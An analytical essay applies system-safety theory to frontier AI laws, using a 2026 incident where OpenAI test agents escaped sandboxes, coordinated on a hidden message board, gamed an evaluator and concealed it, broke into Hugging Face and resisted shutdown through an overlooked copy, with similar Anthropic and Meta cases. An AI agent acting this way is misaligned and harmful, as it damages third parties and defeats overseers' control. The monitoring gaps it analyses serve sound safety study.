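# Regulations and other safeguards for frontier AI models, judged by system safety

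## System safety and the difference between a faulty part and an unsafe system

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Several laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. People use the same model for software, medical questions, scientific research and long computer tasks that it carries out with little supervision, so the possible harms vary. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or adopted many safeguards, including published safety plans, tests before release, incident reports, outside audits, powers to shut a model down and liability for damage. Some of these are law, some are pending bills and some are promises by the companies.

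System safety is the engineering discipline of finding, removing and controlling hazards across a whole system, including the people and institutions around a machine. By its standard, a safeguard that catches defects in a frontier AI model may still be a poor one if harm can arise from how the model, its users, its developer and the authorities interact.

System safety grew out of American missile programmes. When engineers developed the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, nobody was specifically responsible for safety, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). Each designer, manager and engineer answered for the reliability of one component or subsystem. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that problems between components went unnoticed until it was too late, and investigators traced a large share of the early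 accidents to flaws in design, operations and management. Airlines and nuclear operators had changed their designs slowly and learned as they went, but the missile builders, much like AI developers today, kept introducing unproven technology with little experience to draw on.

In system safety, "loss" and "hazard" have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked spacecraft or stolen information. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, two aircraft that fly too close together are in a hazardous state even if they miss each other. The distinction is useful because, as Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, designers cannot control every condition that contributes to an accident, but they can try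 to rule out states that the system should never enter.

A component fault occurs when one part, such as a model or a filter, fails to meet its specification. A system-level failure is harm that arises from how parts, people and organisations interact, even when each part works as specified. For example, a driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes work. Suppose an AI model follows its rules in every answer, a filter blocks everything on its list, and staff review alerts in the order their manual sets. A user who spreads a dangerous project over forty accounts may still get through, because nobody was assigned to compare activity across accounts.

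### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. It arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. It was to slow down with a parachute and then with descent engines. The onboard software had to shut off the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs detected contact with the ground. The engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute.

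A review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, reconstructed the failure in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The software read the sensors a hundred times a second, treated two positive readings in a row as a landing, and stored the result. At 40 metres above the surface, it began to act on the stored result and cut the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4. It sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

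In Leveson's reading, no component failed. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software responded to it the way its engineers had been told it should respond to a landing signal. The designers had missed the interaction between the two, so making the legs and the computer more reliable would not have saved the lander.

The board was more critical of the software. Its engineers had been told to make it ignore premature signals, and the board found that they had not implemented this properly. But JPL's board also found that the written requirement did not describe the false signals from leg deployment, so the designers did not account for them. For the next lander, engineers added one line of code that cleared the stored result. Whether the loss began with a component fault therefore depends on whether the code is judged by its purpose or by the details its designers had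 in writing. Leveson's example is less clear-cut than she presents it, but it still supports her point, because a test of the software against those details could easily have missed the error, and the error was harmless until it was combined with the signal from the legs.

There were also problems with review and management. After the loss of a sister craft that September, JPL set up a team of more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. The team identified a premature touchdown signal as one possibility, but the contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave them an incorrect description of the software and its testing, which left them with no concerns. JPL's board also noted that the project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder, and that the laboratory's line managers had essentially no view into the work.

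### Why reliability is a different property

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. The Polar Lander shows that reliable parts are not enough to ensure safety. A system that is reliable as a whole can also be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing poison into the neighbourhood.

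A system can also be safe without reliable parts. On old railways, a weight pulled the signal arm down to "stop" if the cable broke, so a broken signal halted trains. Similarly, JPL's board judged that sturdier logic would have improved the lander's chances of surviving a false touchdown signal, even with the same noisy sensors. Human operators do not always make a system safer by reliably following procedures. Some have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not fit the circumstances, and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators' adherence to their training contributed to the accident.

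Making a part more reliable can make the system less safe. A stronger tank, for example, bursts less often but at a higher pressure, which does more damage. For this reason, Leveson wants engineers to start from hazards and work down to the parts. Engineers who start by perfecting each part may miss a hazard entirely.

### Safety as control

Leveson built a general model of accidents on this idea, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models explain an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. STAMP explains it as a failure of control, in which whoever or whatever was responsible for enforcing necessary limits on the system's behaviour did not do so.

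The basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives orders that change a process and receives feedback about its new state. The controller uses this feedback to update its picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model, and chooses the next order based on that model. A thermostat's model holds little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller needs a far richer one. According to Dobbe's summary of the theory, control is possible only if the controller has a goal that includes the safety limits, ways to affect and observe the process, and an adequate model of how it behaves.

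Many accidents begin when the process model no longer matches the process. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship out of Zeebrugge believing that the loading doors were shut, when they were open. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a signal that was prompt and accurate, but it showed only that power had reached a valve, not that the valve had moved.

A controller with a false picture can go wrong in four ways, and the lander's engines illustrate all of them:

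- The controller does not give a necessary order. Without a shutdown order after touchdown, the engines keep running and the lander may overturn.
- The controller gives an order when it does harm, such as a shutdown order in mid-air.
- The order comes at the wrong time. A shutdown one second after touchdown is the right order too late.
- An action that has to last for a certain time ends too early or too late. Braking thrust must continue until the legs reach the ground, and on this mission it ended at 40 metres.

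The actual loss fits more than one of these descriptions, and it matters little which one an analyst chooses. The list helps an analyst search a design before any accident has happened, which is the purpose of STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP. She adds that a controller may give the right order and those below may not follow it, a possibility that matters a good deal for regulation.

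The same loop repeats at every level of an industry, from the legislature through agencies, company management and projects down to the operators and the machine. Laws, standards and budgets pass down the hierarchy, while test results, audits, accident reports and whistleblowers' complaints pass up. Leveson calls this arrangement the control structure, and her cases show how it decays. A Milstar satellite never reached its proper orbit because of a typing error in a file of launch data, which no one caught because each group assumed that another was testing with the real file. The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed because it reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, which had a different flight path, and one of the software's assumptions no longer held. Delay also weakens control, since a standard may take years to write while the technology keeps changing.

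In this theory, the controller doesn't have to be a government. Leveson thinks companies should preferably take responsibility, because they directly control design and operation, and that government should step in where they are unwilling or unable to. A regulator who sets goals and leaves the methods to the company still needs feedback on whether the company is meeting them. According to the official reports, a badly managed move from close supervision to looser "insight" was a factor in the loss of the Polar Lander and in two other space losses of the period.

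### Swiss cheese and normal accidents

Two other theories of accidents are better known than STAMP. In one, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. This comparison encourages people to add layers, and AI companies often describe their protections this way, as a series of defences made up of training, filters, monitoring and human review.

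Leveson objects that the image is attractive because it is easy to grasp, but oversimplifies how accidents happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies disaster research to AI, adds that the model treats failures as random, whereas real risk depends on how the system fits together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut power to that system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Because one cause can disable several safeguards at once, counting the layers overstates how much protection they give.

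The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from Three Mile Island that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in some systems. He argued that these systems have so many unfamiliar interactions that operators cannot follow what is happening, and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices make matters worse, in his view, because they add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system at all if an accident would be catastrophic.

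Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept most of Perrow's diagnosis but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which is among the least effective. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does when it divides the sky into sectors and keeps wide gaps between aircraft. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing the cause, just as lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

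The reply answers Perrow's claim that every added control adds risk, but it is weaker against his advice not to build. Dulac and colleagues concede that simpler designs may give up some function and efficiency, and that engineers cannot settle how much risk is acceptable in exchange for keeping them. That is a large concession for frontier models, whose selling point is their breadth of function.

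### From spacecraft to AI

Dobbe's 2022 chapter is an early attempt to apply Leveson's lessons to AI in full. Dobbe defines an AI system as the technical artefact together with the people and institutions around it, and argues that choices about the model alone cannot make that system safe. In one example, developers correct the bias in a program that predicts crime, but police officers still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The developers then retrain the program on those arrests, and the bias returns through a feedback loop that no test of the program would include.

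Another example is the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016. American accident investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so, and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. The control system worked within its limits, but the driver relied on it beyond them. These cases are persuasive, but they concern narrow systems with a known place of use. An analyst can draw a boundary around a police force or a car much more easily than around a general-purpose model, a difficulty that Dobbe discussed in 2025.

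Kroll and colleagues find that most current practice addresses components rather than whole systems. They regard scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), resistance to manipulated inputs and "alignment" with human values as properties of a component. Responsible design needs these properties, but they do not establish safety. This is true even when a company puts nearly everything into one large model, because treating the model as one component hides the many inputs and human decisions inside it. Kroll and colleagues also question the value of a security audit when a company's leaders routinely ship products that fail it.

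They also reject talk of existential risk from AI because they think it draws attention away from harm caused by existing systems, much of it to people who are already marginalised. Frontier AI laws, by contrast, mostly address rare and severe events such as the loss of control over a model. The disagreement is about which losses an analysis should put first, and STAMP leaves that choice to its users. A regulator can therefore adopt the method without adopting their priorities. Their objection has force against analyses of machines that nobody has built, because there is no actual control structure to examine, but much less against analyses of models that companies already run.

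Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, but they list as an open question whether its tools need to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures. They also warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame it sets, and that the more detailed the frame, the greater the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed. A year without accidents is only weak evidence of safety. The paper's example from finance is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

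### Questions to put to a safeguard

Leveson's conditions for control, together with this warning, suggest what to ask of any safeguard for frontier models:

- Who can act? A named person or body must have the responsibility and the authority, or each party may assume, as with the Milstar file, that another is dealing with the matter.
- What can they do? A regulator who can only request a document has a different kind of control from one who can stop a deployment, and either power is worth little if the company can ignore it.
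- What do they learn? Feedback should describe the state of the system itself. A certificate that a company completed its tests may resemble the valve signal at Three Mile Island, which was accurate and beside the point.
- Do they learn it in time? Information has to arrive while an order can still prevent the loss, and the order needs time to take effect. A report that is useful for next year's rules may be useless for this week's emergency.
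- Do they see beyond the model? The people in charge need a view of the users, the tools and computers that a model can reach, the staff who watch over it, and the other companies involved, because a system-level failure can leave every test of the model unchanged.

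## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing these agents internally, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident is a test case for system safety because several safeguards failed together and people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

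### What happened between May and July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had left off protections that it builds into its public products. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part.

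Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

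On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) corrected this account. The agents already had a cheat that worked on every task, which had taken them only four hours to develop. They broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honest. This could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

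The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, reviewed the whole period from May to July in a September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concluded that the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

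OpenAI's two accounts from August make it possible to compare what the agents did with what people at the company knew:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
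| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, repaired the service and blocked the routes they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not know about the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
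| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of research computers | An alert led staff to the agents. They made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the next day |
| 23–29 July | One overlooked version of the research model kept running | OpenAI shut the model down in stages and found the last version on 29 July |

### Where feedback was missing or late

In the control structure for this test, the agents were the controlled process. Evaluation staff chose the agents' tasks, tools and limits. Security staff watched the network, and managers could pause or restart the work. Hugging Face had no role in the structure until the agents reached the company, and government was at a level above both companies.

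Feedback from the agents to the staff was weak from the start. OpenAI already had a monitor that flagged misconduct by reading its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons towards an answer. It used the monitor on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

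An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. The on-call staff knew about the message board that day, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. In Leveson's terms, these leaders had a wrong process model, and they treated a system-level failure as a component fault. They repaired the compromised software and let the tests restart, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

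On 6 July, within two days of the outage, OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw. It had an established route for reporting software flaws to the people who could fix them, but there was apparently no such route for reports of strange behaviour by agents, even inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue.

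All four of Leveson's kinds of unsafe control action occurred. Nobody ordered a stop on 27 June. The 7 July order to restart was harmful and also ended the pause too early. The 19 July order to stop the tests came too late, six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

The agents also began to take orders from one another, which nobody at OpenAI had planned for. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A test of a single agent could have found the hesitation but missed the effect of the second agent's message.

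Several safeguards shared causes of failure. The shared service was supposed to give agents the software they needed without opening the internet to them, but they used it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. Because the work was an internal test, it also lacked the standing instructions, automatic review of actions and reasoning monitor that OpenAI used elsewhere. These are meant to be separate layers, but the company's choices about how to run the test removed them together. The test was itself meant to be a safeguard, as was the piece of zirconium that came loose and blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor.

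Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. Its announcement on 16 July should have been valuable feedback for OpenAI, but OpenAI read it the way a customer would, with concern for its own data. Three days later, a separate alert inside OpenAI started the investigation that connected the alert to the intrusion. OpenAI staff found stolen credentials, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

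Government had even less information. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that no federal rule requires American developers to report on internal models or incidents, although California sets deadlines for reporting some of them. After the incident, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general began inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

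OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, the independent investigators, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the weeks before the restart, when staff had their best chances to intervene.

### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

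That search missed a set of runs, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting records to share with METR. The runs included a fourth incident, which dated from January, before any of the events at OpenAI. It had gone unrecognised for about seven months, so the records came to light too late to help anyone stop the test.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The News reported that a Meta model had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. A mistake in the test setup had left the internet open to the models at Anthropic and Meta, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment. Fortune (2026) names the testing company in Meta's case as Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner. Two competing developers therefore had the same weak point, and neither could have found it by examining only its own model.

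Better isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

Reports of more cases involving OpenAI's agents followed. In September, outside researchers reported that the agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack (Willison, 2026). In November, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case OpenAI has identified from its own models, but it was plainly not an isolated one. It is hard to say how many others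 there were, since most known cases come from companies searching their own files.

### Misaligned agents or poor corporate oversight

Experts disagree about the main failure behind the incident. In the UN panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that coincided: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel finds that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what models can do. It is more worried that agents trained by today's methods may develop their own goals, break safety rules they understand, and hide what they are doing.

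Misaligned goals explain why the July repair did not last. Staff closed particular routes, but the agents kept searching and found others. They are also a reason to examine training, because OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of it. In control terms, the developer was unknowingly giving the model a wrong instruction. But misaligned goals do not explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why nobody had switched on a monitor that the company already owned.

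Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, respond that corporate oversight failed, while the technical system did not. They argue that the system had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Leveson explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander similarly. Nguyen and colleagues agree, and warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

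The timeline supports these critics' claims about the decisions people made. OpenAI's later experiments also support them, since the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. But poor oversight alone does not explain why these agents attacked another company, because plenty of software runs under lax supervision without doing so. Nguyen and colleagues also go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did eventually stop them, but its first attempt failed within days.

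Tucker and colleagues also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intentions, since it is only text that is plausible given the training data and the context. They may be right, but if that text helps staff predict a break-in, it is useful feedback for a safety engineer whether or not the agent has intentions.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The panel's brief attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and deployment, and it discusses liability, though it considers causation and reasonable care hard to establish for advanced AI. Its critics do not deny that the agents did what the records show. The two sides disagree about which level of the control structure to examine first. For this incident, the critics have the better case, because OpenAI had both the warnings and the means to stop the test before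 anyone outside was harmed. The panel's concern applies more strongly to future models because, as the panel notes, stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

Each view implies a different remedy. If the main problem is misalignment, developers need to change how they train agents. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but makes no recommendations. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. One of its members, the engineer Qinghua Lu, calls for "system-level assurance", protection that covers both the AI and the system around it. Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies liable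 for the harm, which would give managers a reason to pay for careful security before a test begins. Engineers at OpenAI would still need a way to detect that a test had gone wrong.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 27 June the alarm was real and the staff knew its source, so this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in if someone had classed the alert as severe enough. However, this is a company rule, and OpenAI can change it.

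## The laws and bills, and what they apply to

OpenAI can at any time drop its new rule about pausing tests. A law removes that option, but only for the models and companies it covers. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, and a federal bill is before Congress. In all five, the duties depend on how much computation was used to train the model, and in the American ones they also depend on the company's size. These figures are fairly easy to check, but they are little help in judging what people connect a model to or who oversees it.

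### Four laws and a bill

California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they plan to assess and limit severe risks. It also covers incident reports and whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

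New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said the fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The law's fines match New York's. The National Law Review reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. According to a Mondaq comparison of three states' laws, Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, and private citizens cannot sue to enforce the main duties in any of the three.

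The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models and have a policy on copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

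The AI Act allowed the European Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but not the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

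The American federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split the draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

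According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), most violations of the bill could each cost a developer up to $1 million a day in penalties. Defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November, but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people.

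If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

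The table uses the July text of the federal bill.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |
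| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | All general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ | No revenue test | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Above 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

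For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million state fine is 0.02 per cent of that revenue. The European maximum would be $150 million, and a single violation under the federal bill would have to last 150 days to cost as much. The state fines are therefore a weak deterrent, unless a court counts many violations or the company fears the publicity more than the fine.

The American laws also count only certain kinds of harm. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.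 California and Illinois use the same figures. A thousand separate incidents that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion in damage, but none would qualify. In Leveson's terms, the legislators have chosen which losses to prevent, and have left out harm that accumulates slowly across many users.

### What a computation threshold catches and misses

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while making a model. Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

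C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Three imaginary models fall on different sides of the legal lines:

- A small model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.
- A medium model with 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵. It is above the European line and below the American one.
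- A large model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, so all the laws cover it.

Suppose a start-up gives the small model a web browser, a tool for running code, a bank account and an account with a company that makes DNA to order, while the large model only answers questions in a chat window and has no tools. The American laws place all their duties on the large model's developer and none on the start-up. The threshold is based on what it took to make each model, so connecting a model to a laboratory doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold.

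European law partly addresses this. A model that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must consider criteria such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. This would help with the small model if the Commission learned about the start-up's tools, but it would not be alerted to them automatically.

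A chain of agents is harder to cover. A company might buy a planning agent from one supplier, a coding agent from another and a browsing agent from a third, with models that took 8 × 10²⁵, 5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁶, but the laws count each model separately, so none of them is a frontier model in the United States. In Europe all three pass the threshold, and each supplier must assess its own model. Only the buyer can see how the agents pass instructions to one another, but it has no duties as a developer because it trained none of the models. In the July incident, an agent resumed an attack because another agent told it to, and the same could happen in this chain between agents from different companies.

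The federal bill has a further gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This reasonably protects a developer from blame for other people's faulty programs. But in a system-level failure, each supplier can argue that its own part worked as specified and that the combination caused the harm.

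Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models perform better when they have more computation to reason with after training, and a threshold on training computation doesn't include it.

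Even the training figure is open to dispute. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, and it is unclear whether the computation that produced the text should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about training runs that fail and have to be restarted, and about models that keep learning while people use them. The federal bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, but its definition does not settle the other questions. A company just below the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever way of counting kept it there.

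Thresholds based on training computation still have advantages. A developer can estimate the computation and know its duties before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure without judging what the model might do. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would reflect the hazard better, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. This is a serious drawback in any control structure, because most feedback about a model starts with the developer's own tests.

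A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The federal bill lets the new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise its thresholds to keep the list of covered models short, but not lower them. If a low-compute training method made small models dangerous, the under secretary would have to wait for Congress to act. The AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold.

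Revenue is the other common test. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a company that passes the computation threshold is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts universities and small companies from these further duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing, regardless of what model it is training.

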